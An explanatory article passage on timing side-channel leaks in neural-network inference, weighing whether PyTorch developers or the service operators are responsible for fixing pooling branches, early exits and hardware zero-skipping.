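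Intel and Nvidia confirmed the FeatureBleed findings but told Asher and colleagues that they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, because the timing differences come from the optimisations that make their products fast. They recommended defences in software. But under PyTorch's security guidance, whoever runs the server is responsible for separating tenants.

### Are such leaks framework bugs?

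The main argument for treating timing leaks as bugs is that framework developers are best placed to fix them. A clinic cannot inspect compiled pooling code, and few providers would think to. One change to PyTorch reaches everyone who updates, whereas padding has to be set up and tested separately for each service. The fix can also have little effect on speed. Replacing the branches in Torch added about 1 percent to running time, and PyTorch's vectorised pooling avoids the branch and is faster.

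PyTorch's developers, however, do not promise constant running time, so code that returns the right answer at varying speed still does what they said it would. The published attack also works only under narrow conditions, which may explain why Meta paid no reward. Fixing one loop would leave other sources of variation, as Shukla and colleagues acknowledge. Guaranteeing constant running time throughout PyTorch would take much more work, because developers would have to check every operator, compiler and processor with each release. Any loss of speed would also affect users who don't need the protection.

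The answer probably differs by leak. The pooling branch is a good candidate for a framework fix, since developers can easily remove it without changing any predictions. An early exit is meant to save time on easy images, so the time difference is hardly a bug. Only the people who deploy the network can decide whether its inputs are sensitive. Zero-skipping happens in the hardware, so a framework can at most work around it.

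Developers could also offer constant-time operators as an option. PyTorch already has a setting that makes it use reproducible algorithms, even where they are slower. A similar setting for sensitive data would avoid slowing inference for other users, but it would need a clear list of the operators and processors it covers. Without one, providers might assume it hides more than it does.
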